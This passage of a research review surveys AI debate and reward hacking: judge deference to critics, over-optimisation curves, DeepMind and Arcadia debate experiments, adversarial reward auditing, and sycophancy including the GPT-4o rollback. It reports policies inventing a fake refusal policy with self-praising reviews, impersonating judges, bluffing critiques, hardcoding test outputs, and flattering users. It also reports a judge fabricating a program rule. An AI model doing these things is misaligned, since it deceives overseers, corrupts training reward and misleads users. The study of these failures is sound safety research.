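The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection differently. A program printed 4 when the input was 0, although the right answer was 1, and the critic correctly named this input as a failure. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, but the program contained no such rule. The judge accepted the program and reported 99% confidence.

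Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' reasoning to see how common each pattern was. In the three successful pairings, judges who reached a correct verdict had done some of their own checking in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. The smaller Qwen judge also checked less with a critic. No human confirmed these labels, so the drop within each pairing is better evidence than the exact percentages.

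The June update casts some doubt on the second condition. With the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Cases that defeat the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the difference. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the improvement comes from judges deferring to a better-informed critic, even though the judges were told to verify the answer. A judge can write out verification steps and still reach the conclusion the critic suggested.

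If the judge mostly copies the critic, a developer could get nearly the same verdicts by asking the critic directly. But the critic is the same model as the proposer, and the developer wanted a separate judge because that model's answers weren't trustworthy enough on their own. Copying works well if the critic is both capable and honest, but gives little protection otherwise.

The sample is also small. Both conditions failed in the same two code pairings, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more. The successful pairings included the most capable models, and their success may have had other causes. Every judge came from the critic's model family and may miss the same errors.

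More importantly, the critic was free to agree, so the game was not zero-sum. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also said the setup sounded more like a grader with extra scaffolding than an adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was not adversarial. The judge could treat the critic's stance as a second opinion, which it couldn't do with a critic like Bob, who always attacks.

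### People and models judging assigned sides

The clearest recent result for human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which assigned both debaters their sides. The debates covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three short turns each. Neither had a secret text to quote from.

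People picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Another group questioned a single consultant, and its accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The contrast is encouraging but exaggerated, because the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing and had more room to improve. The two groups' changes differ by almost 19 points, but their final accuracies differ by only about 9. The researchers also assigned the consultant a falsehood half the time, so this was the weaker form of the comparison.

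AI judges gained less from the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that was not statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Gemma was far less capable than the debaters, so a capable critic is not enough to improve a weak judge's verdict. When one of two equally skilled debaters has to defend a falsehood, a weak judge may learn more from the false side than from the true one.

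Debate also gave a judge little or no help in spotting subtly sabotaged AI safety research, according to a November 2026 note by Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*.

### Accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one

In the three successful code and logic pairings of Elasky and colleagues, debate improved on consultancy mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Such false endorsements fell from 18.3% of all verdicts under consultancy to 8.3% under debate for Gemini, from 27.7% to 18.5% for Claude Opus, and from 16.0% to 8.7% for the larger Qwen pairing. False rejections, in which the judge turns down a right answer, changed by less than three percentage points. About a quarter of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, so its judge accepted roughly 60% of the wrong programs under consultancy and about a third under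 debate.

The result is different for Claude Opus when the baseline is its verdict on the answer alone. Only 16.0% of those verdicts were false endorsements, slightly fewer than after a debate, but 21.0% were false rejections. The critic helped mostly by confirming correct answers, which cut false rejections to 0.8% of verdicts.

In training, accepting a wrong answer is usually a worse error than rejecting a correct one. Suppose a policy can write a terse correct proof, a correct proof with every step spelled out, or a wrong proof with a confident summary. The judge accepts the terse proof 60% of the time, the longer one 90% of the time and the wrong one 40% of the time. It often rejects terse proofs unfairly, but training moves the policy to the longer correct proof. If the judge instead accepts the wrong proof 95% of the time, training moves the policy to that proof, and the judge's mistake,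 which may have been rare at first, becomes common.

False rejections can still do harm. When training subtracts a group average, a right answer that the judge rejects becomes less probable if the judge accepts others in its group. If the judge rejects every right answer to a hard question, the policy cannot learn to answer it. But after a false rejection, a policy can often find another right answer that the judge accepts, whereas a false endorsement rewards it for continuing to be wrong. Even with a critic, the larger Qwen pairing's judge accepted about a third of the wrong programs, and training would favour whatever those programs had in common.

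## Reward hacking with and without an opponent

A judge's accuracy at the start of training is a poor predictor of its accuracy later. A judge that is right four times out of five at first can become nearly useless, because training moves the policy towards outputs the judge overrates.

### How over-optimisation unfolds

Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against a small model and scored the results with the large one.

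The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose at first, peaked and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. For best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, true quality followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

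Here $\alpha$ is the early rate of improvement and $\beta$ measures how quickly the scorer's errors offset that improvement. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ for best-of-N. Quality peaks at $d = 1.25$, which means picking the best of about 12 answers. At $d = 2.5$, or the best of about 1,400, the chosen answer is no better than a random one, although its measured score is much higher.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy's outputs become less like the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may nearly always be better in that data, so the model learns to reward length and keeps doing so long after extra words stop helping. Random errors alone would slow the improvement in quality but not reverse it. If the score is quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, quality rises by half a point on average for each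 extra point of score.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped. A policy with six billion parameters peaked at about the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. But Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate the scorer, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once policies could.

### A better judge and a better trick

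By 2026, even a small policy could hack its reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with language models as judges. They treated the scores of the open model gpt-oss-120b as correct. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate those scores, which ranged from 0 to 9, then used these models as judges to train policies on general requests such as writing and advice.

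Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Most policies trained with them eventually earned the full 9 points from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but even the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, did not prevent the fall. A drift penalty did not prevent it either, and neither did a rubric that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request.

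Other judges reasoned step by step before scoring. For policies trained with these judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then sharply. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the higher scores did not reflect better answers. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, one policy refused, citing an invented platform policy against writing essays. It then marked the end of its response, added a review praising the refusal, and wrote out the invented policy, which specifically forbade the requested essay. It used the same strategy in all 100 examples that the researchers checked.

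The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this eight-billion-parameter policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put it above Gemini 2.5. The researchers rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b to target the trick, but the trick still worked.

Ordinary tests of the judges gave little warning. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the largest judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the best with reasoning scored 89.3. The episode also shows that when researchers use a model as the stand-in for the truth, a policy can fool that model too, so a rising score is weak evidence that the policy has improved. Competition maths avoids this problem because each question has a known answer.

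### Turning the policy's ability against its own tricks

Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else in training prevents it. In debate, the policy itself provides this safeguard by playing the opponent, Bob.

Suppose Alice discovers that a fake endorsement raises the judge's acceptance of her wrong answers from 30% to 80%. Without an opponent, the trick adds an average of 0.5 to her reward for each wrong answer for as long as the judge stays the same. If she has an opponent, Bob, a critique that leads the judge to ignore the endorsement adds an average of 0.5 to his reward. Bob rarely gets to practise against the trick if it appears in one solution in a hundred, but if it appears in 90, he meets it almost every time, and training soon strengthens any critique that exposes it. The trick therefore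 adds less to Alice's reward as it becomes more common.

Bob's skill can also grow with Alice's because they share weights, whereas a fixed judge does not improve during training. A policy that gets better at algebra should get better at spotting bad algebra, so the minimum over critiques in the max-min objective can keep pace with the maximum over answers.

But Bob's dishonest tricks can improve too, and the judge is no better prepared for them than for Alice's. Experiments are needed to find out whether exposing Alice's tricks helps more than Bob's tricks hurt.

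### The DeepMind runs

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported the most direct test so far. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as the policy and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Half were for training and half for validation.

As described earlier, Alice received a reward of $r$ and Bob received $1 - r$. Bob could reason privately at any length, but the researchers penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

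To track the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It compares the judge's verdicts with the true answers:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The judge accepts $a$ correct answers and $b$ wrong ones, and rejects $c$ correct answers and $d$ wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

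Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 answers are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.63. Later it accepts 69 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.20. Alice's average reward has risen from 0.75 to 0.96, although she solves no more problems. Kenton and colleagues defined reward hacking as a fall in the MCC during training.

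With the judge alone, the MCC fell steadily. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then declined, as in the 2022 curves. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. A third run used RLVR to show what a perfect judge could achieve.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
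| True answers (RLVR) | 77.3% |

The unrounded figures give the share of the gap that debate recovered:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

This percentage sounds more impressive than the two-point difference behind it, and it is sensitive to the RLVR result, which comes from a single run. The share would be 37% if the RLVR peak had been one point higher and 57% if it had been one point lower. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

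Sustaining accuracy matters more than reaching a higher peak, because a developer who trains on tasks without known answers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so cannot tell when to stop. With debate, stopping late reduced accuracy only slightly.

Some of that stability may be due to slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so Alice may have followed the same curve more slowly. Training a single policy equally slowly would show how much this matters. Slower training less naturally explains the higher peak or the difference in what the two policies eventually wrote.

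The researchers also looked for the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared by having Alice from one stage of training play against Bob from a slightly earlier or later stage. Alice improved against a fixed Bob for roughly the first 40% of training, and Bob improved against a fixed Alice for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of cycling.

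### What Alice wrote with and without Bob

The lone policy often wrote fake reviews like those in the problem about the secretary's letters. By 30% through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text written as if by the judge or Bob, and by 60% nearly all did. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, relied on unproved shortcuts and sometimes described the problem itself as faulty. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

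These tricks spread easily because they work on any topic. A fake endorsement is as useful in geometry as in probability, whereas a theorem about triangles helps with only some problems. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the policy trained with true answers fell well behind on new problems, while the reward of the policy trained by the judge dropped much less. This suggests that persuading the judge generalises more easily than doing maths. Rewarding hacking on a few problems could therefore affect behaviour on many others.

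With Bob present, Alice's late solutions contained no such impersonation. She still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem faulty. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, and when he found none, he quibbled about wording, for instance whether a number had to be real. These quibbles sometimes won him a vote or two but rarely a majority.

One debate from late in training shows the mechanism working as intended. The task was to find the smallest possible value of $EF$ given that $E + F = 8$, where $E$ is the sum of the ratios $x/y$, $y/z$ and $z/x$ for positive numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$, and $F$ is the sum of their reciprocals. Alice wrote the product as $E(8-E)$ and looked for the smallest $E$ that three positive numbers allow. The three ratios are the roots of a cubic equation, and she used a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for all three roots to be real. This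 gave $E \approx 3.62$ and a product of about 15.86.

Bob objected that at this value the cubic has only one real root, so no suitable $x$, $y$ and $z$ exist. The judge tested the claim. Three real roots would have required $E$ to be exactly 3 there, which it is not, so the judge ruled against Alice without needing to find the true minimum, which is $22\sqrt{11} - 57$, or about 15.97.

### A weaker judge and players told to mislead

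The researchers also limited the weakened judge described earlier to replies of fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems by itself. The policy trained without an opponent hacked this judge very quickly. Debate slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal, in which Alice could answer the critique, slowed it further. With the rebuttal, Alice reached nearly the same accuracy under the weakened judge as she did under the normal judge without one. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal didn't help the normal judge, because a single critique had already kept it reliable.

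The transcripts are less encouraging than the quantitative results. Bob mostly bluffed before the weakened judge, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the question. The judge was easily swayed without a rebuttal from Alice. When Alice could reply, she used bold type, capital letters and accusations of her own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in its short verdicts.

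Kenton and colleagues also told some players to mislead. In one prompt, they told Alice to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first she did this clumsily, and once wrote in the visible solution that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training overrode the prompt, with or without Bob, and she eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as under normal instructions. With the normal judge, verdicts again stayed more reliable under debate than with the judge alone.

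A similar prompt told Bob to push the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict. Bob invented arithmetic errors, and training did not stop this. The judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob. A noisy judge can still train a policy well, as long as right answers receive more reward on average than wrong ones.

The researchers acknowledge that an instruction in a prompt is a mild form of misalignment. Alice could already do the maths, and being right was the easiest way to win. A model that had acquired the goal of misleading people during its own training might be much harder to correct.

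### What failed

Several plausible alternatives did no better than the lone judge, and some did worse. One was the pairwise judging mentioned earlier, which gave the whole reward to the preferred solution. The policy hacked the judge faster under this scheme, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. The scheme was meant to make a wrong solution look less convincing beside a correct one.

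Another variation required Alice to write short, numbered steps, which should have been easier to check. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took up capacity needed for the mathematics.

Preliminary runs with draws and with fixed critics showed that changes to the debate itself could also remove its advantage. Kenton and colleagues conclude from these runs that Bob has to learn together with Alice.

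The most serious failure came from leaving Bob's critiques unlimited. He came to dominate the game with long critiques, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, a correct solution earns her no more reward than a wrong one, so she has nothing to learn from. Bob has a natural advantage because he can fit his attack to her solution, while she has to prepare for every possible attack. The researchers now think debate training produces a critic that hacks the judge by default, unless something restrains the players.

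Their 150-word limit solved the problem, but a subtle error may take more words than that to explain, and a critic that has to be brief will favour errors that are easy to state. In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose even as the critic learned to win with false critiques. The success of debate at DeepMind therefore depended on details that a developer without an answer key would have found hard to tune. With no word limit, such a developer would have seen Bob's reward rise but would have had no direct way to learn that Alice's accuracy was collapsing.

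### Choosing among fifty answers

Full training runs are expensive, so a cheaper test would help researchers find such details. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (July 2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment replaced training with selection. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In the longest version, it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. This version produced more than 50,000 texts per question and cost about $500.

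A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the exchanges. It answered only "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" became the score. Picking the highest-scoring of 20 solutions imitates a proposer under strong pressure to win, and picking the lowest-scoring of 10 critiques does the same for the critic. The researchers could increase either pressure separately without changing any model's weights.

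The experiment used 28 questions from three areas: competitive programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with coloured grids, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Without a critic, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. On the programs and proofs, it lowered accuracy while the proposer's win rate rose, which is over-optimisation on a small scale.

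Adding a critic reduced reward hacking for both programs and proofs, but a randomly chosen critique reduced it about as much as the harshest of ten. Adding a rebuttal helped further with programs and puzzles but hurt with proofs. Choosing the best rebuttal also had no measurable benefit. The pattern held for other debaters and judges, and for 30 randomly selected questions.

Extra text explains only part of debate's benefit. Letting the proposer think for as long as the whole debate took improved its accuracy, but debate still did better on programs and puzzles. For Lean proofs, the extra thinking helped more than the debate.

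The harshest critique sometimes raises an objection that an ordinary critique does not. One program had to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree, and it used a formula that matched the single example in the question. An ordinary critique calculated 6 steps for a tree with a centre and two leaves, and concluded that the formula was right for that case. The harshest critique calculated 4 steps for the same tree and called the formula wrong because it gives 6. The judge's score for the program fell from 0.59 to 0.

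The correct value is 5. The first step reaches one leaf, and reaching the other takes 4 more steps on average. The judge accepted the winning critique's incorrect arithmetic along with its conclusion about the program. The critique was selected because it persuaded the judge, and its conclusion happened to be right. For another program, where even the best critic could not find a failing input, selecting harsher critiques lowered accuracy.

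A follow-up comment on the note compares averaging the judge's scores over ten critiques with keeping only the lowest score. Averaging helped a lot, and keeping the lowest score helped very little beyond that, except for programs with a rebuttal. In this experiment, most of the benefit therefore came from having several critiques rather than from selecting the harshest.

### Does the critic have to learn?

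DeepMind's fixed critics failed, while Arcadia Alignment did well with a critic that had received no optimisation. The most likely explanation is that a policy needs time to learn how to exploit a fixed critic. Arcadia selected among solutions that Sonnet would have written anyway, so none of them was shaped by experience of what the critic tends to miss. In training, the same critic reviews Alice's work thousands of times, so a fixed critic becomes another part of a fixed scorer. The biography writers described earlier, for example, learned to avoid a frozen critic's objections by writing less.

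Selection also works on each question separately, so a trick can win only if it appears among the 50 solutions to that question. Training can carry a trick discovered on one problem over to all the others, as happened with the fake reviews written by DeepMind's lone policy. Arcadia Alignment mentions this limitation.

The critics may also have differed in quality from the start. Arcadia Alignment used the same model as proposer and critic, and forbade the critic to concede. DeepMind's untrained Bob often conceded, and its fixed critics could fall behind as Alice improved. Some of the disagreement may be noise. DeepMind's runs with fixed critics were preliminary, and Arcadia used too few questions to detect a small benefit from a stronger critic. Arcadia's estimates also became less precise as it selected critiques more strictly.

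If the main explanation is right, a fixed critic should help early in training and stop helping later. Researchers could check this by freezing the critic, Bob, at several stages and continuing to train Alice against each version. A developer who only wants to pick the best of 20 answers may not need to train a critic.

### Remedies without an opponent

Debate competes with simpler ways to limit reward hacking, such as penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality rose and then fell as the policy drifted, and it followed the same curve whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty made training stop earlier on that curve, so it could prevent the fall but not raise the peak. They caution that other training settings might give a different result.

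A developer still has to decide how much drift to allow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate this to the amount of preference data. In their model, the average improvement in quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among possible answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the logarithm is 7.6, so the limit stops rising once $K$ passes 7.6. A hundred times as many comparisons raise the limit on improvement by only 27%. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges fitted the predicted shape closely. More data therefore helps, but very slowly.

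Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and use them to update the reward model on the policy's latest behaviour. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing training into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final quality. Going from one round to four adds $1.39\,\beta d$, and going from four to eight adds another $0.69\,\beta d$. These updates correct differences between the reward model and the people who label the answers, but not those people's own mistakes. If the labellers cannot spot a flaw, the updated model will not learn to penalise it.

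A newer method also uses an opponent, but does so before the policy's training begins. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model by any means. A small classifier, the Auditor, learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers using the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker also earns reward for escaping detection, so each has to keep adapting to the other.

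The Auditor then stops learning and helps to train the real policy. If the reward model gives an answer the score $R$ and the Auditor puts the probability that it is genuine at $A$, the policy receives

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the severity. In a test on 1,000 high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine answers 0.91 on average and exploits 0.89, so its scores could hardly separate them. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, answers with those average values would earn 0.72 if genuine and 0.04 if exploitative.

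The table gives some of the results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The sycophancy rate is how often the model fails to stand by a correct answer when the user disagrees. Gaming means passing visible tests by cheating, such as by writing the expected outputs into the program.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Programs that game the tests | Problems solved on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
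| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a drift penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The drift penalty reduced both kinds of hacking but lost much of what the model had learned. Auditing reduced them further and kept nearly all of the helpfulness. Even with auditing, the model gamed the tests almost five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning.

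Auditing requires access to the reward model's activations. Beigi and colleagues also checked the Auditor's examples of good answers against known measures of success, which fuzzy tasks lack. The final policy is again trained against a fixed scorer. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to hold up because it was trained against a model that was trying to evade it, but it may not do so in a longer run or against a more capable policy.

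Hardly any of these remedies have been compared with debate in the same experiment. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a lone judge, pairwise judging and step-by-step formatting, and used RLVR as an upper reference. They expect debate to keep working for longer than refreshed reward models or limits on optimisation, because it uses the policy's own ability to help the judge, but they report no direct comparison with either. Beigi and colleagues did not include debate among their alternatives. Their results also come from different tasks and smaller models, so the two studies cannot show whether an opponent during training prevents more reward hacking than an auditor trained in advance.

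## Sycophancy and the judge's own beliefs

The maths problems in the DeepMind experiment didn't indicate what the person asking believed. Users of AI models often say what they believe, and judges have their own opinions, so a policy can earn reward by agreeing with them. An opponent can object, but the objection only works if the judge accepts it.

### From a mild preference to a habit

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users asked Claude 1.3 whether it was sure, it wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. One assistant could identify John Donne as the author of the poem "Song", but attributed it to Sylvia Plath when a user did.

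To look for a cause, they had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used the results to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

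Shapira and colleagues explain how training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose a user states a false belief in prompt $x$. Let $y_1$ be an answer that agrees with it and $y_0$ an answer that corrects it. The raters' bias towards agreement is

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x)}\right]$$

averaged over such pairs of answers from the starting model. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly, $B(x)$ is also the gap between the average reward for agreeing and the average reward for correcting. The gap can be negative even if raters usually prefer agreement, because a few overwhelming wins for corrections can outweigh many narrow wins for agreement.

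Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of such pairs, which gives a reward gap of $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. The starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 1$, the ideal trained policy agrees 27% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it agrees 94% of the time, although the raters are no more biased.

Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap in public reward models. For each prompt with a false belief, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of N answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

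Preference training is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. But post-training also includes imitation of example answers, so this result does not isolate the effect of raters' preferences.

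Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the prompt writer's false belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

OpenAI used ratings of this kind in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

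OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model largely because users in a small trial liked it. Since users' approval was also part of the training reward, the trial was a poor way to find out whether the model had learned to please them while getting worse in other ways.

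One remedy is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest sufficient penalty is

$$\lambda = \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average among corrections. If $m_1$ is no larger than $m_0$, no penalty is needed. In the example above, $\lambda$ is 0.41, exactly the bonus for agreement. But the penalty applies only to false beliefs, so developers need to know which beliefs are false. On hard questions, an opponent might help the judge find out.

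### Rivals who never answer each other

Competition does not provide this help by itself: equal flattery cancels, but each player still gains by flattering more than the other.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for an audience's choice. Two open models with eight billion parameters each wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of twenty people, each of whom read two messages and chose one. Each model then learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

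El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, but each pair combines results from two different training runs. The table shows the runs separately. The gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the untrained one exceeds 50%.

| Task and model | What the model learned from | Gain | Deceptive messages, before and after |
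|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Winning messages | 6.3 | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Winning messages and comments | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | Winning messages | 2.4 | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama | Winning messages and comments | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% |

The increases in deception are relative to low starting rates, so the 14% rise is only about 0.3 percentage points, but harmful content became more common on most of the measures even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Real people also preferred a trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. The link between deception and success is less consistent. After training, the Qwen model misrepresented products more often but sold hardly any more of them, and the Llama model gained engagement on social media while spreading less disinformation.

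In this experiment, the rivals wrote their messages separately from the same source text and never answered each other. The audience saw both messages but not the source. If a pitch falsely called a speaker waterproof, the rival could not quote the product description to correct it. The study therefore tests relative rewards without giving opponents a chance to expose each other's errors. It also has no comparison with models trained on ratings of single messages, so it cannot show whether competition made deception worse than ordinary preference training would have.

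### Praise, compost and the moon

Letting the rival reply in a debate could help with some kinds of sycophancy more than others, depending mainly on whether the judge will accept a refutation. These kinds may also differ inside a model. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found that three proposed modes of sycophancy produced very similar text but had clearly separable internal representations.

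Suppose a gardener asks Alice to check his plan for a lettuce bed and then judges her answer himself. Alice could be sycophantic in three ways:

- She could praise his plan, which has no bearing on whether her advice is right.
- She could agree that three 50-litre bags of compost are enough to cover the bed, which measures 4 metres by 1.5 metres, to a depth of 10 centimetres. The bed really needs 600 litres, or 12 bags.
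- She could agree that lettuce grows better if sown under a waxing moon. Suppose that good trials have found no such effect, but the gardener trusts tradition over trials.

The table gives made-up probabilities that he accepts each answer, first without a critic and then after Bob's most damaging critique.

| Subject | Alice's answer | No critic | After Bob's critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Praise** | Sound advice with praise | 0.80 | 0.62 |
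| | The same advice without praise | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| **Compost** | Three bags are enough | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| | Twelve bags are needed | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| **Moon** | Sow under a waxing moon | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| | Ignore the moon | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Bob can reduce the benefit of praise by pointing out that compliments are not evidence about lettuce. In the table, this reduces the advantage of praise from 0.10 to 0.02. Alice still gains slightly by including it, so training does not push her to drop it. Bob can also flatter the gardener, for instance by saying that someone so experienced will surely see the problem with Alice's advice.

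The best evidence from training is that Alice's late solutions in the DeepMind debates contained no fake reviews, which, like praise, are irrelevant to an answer. But having an opponent does not always prevent this kind of persuasion from working. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used extra words, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgement. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.

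The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not expose the manipulative devices. Participants who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. A critic who pointed out the manipulation might therefore have helped, although people who notice such devices may also be better judges in general.

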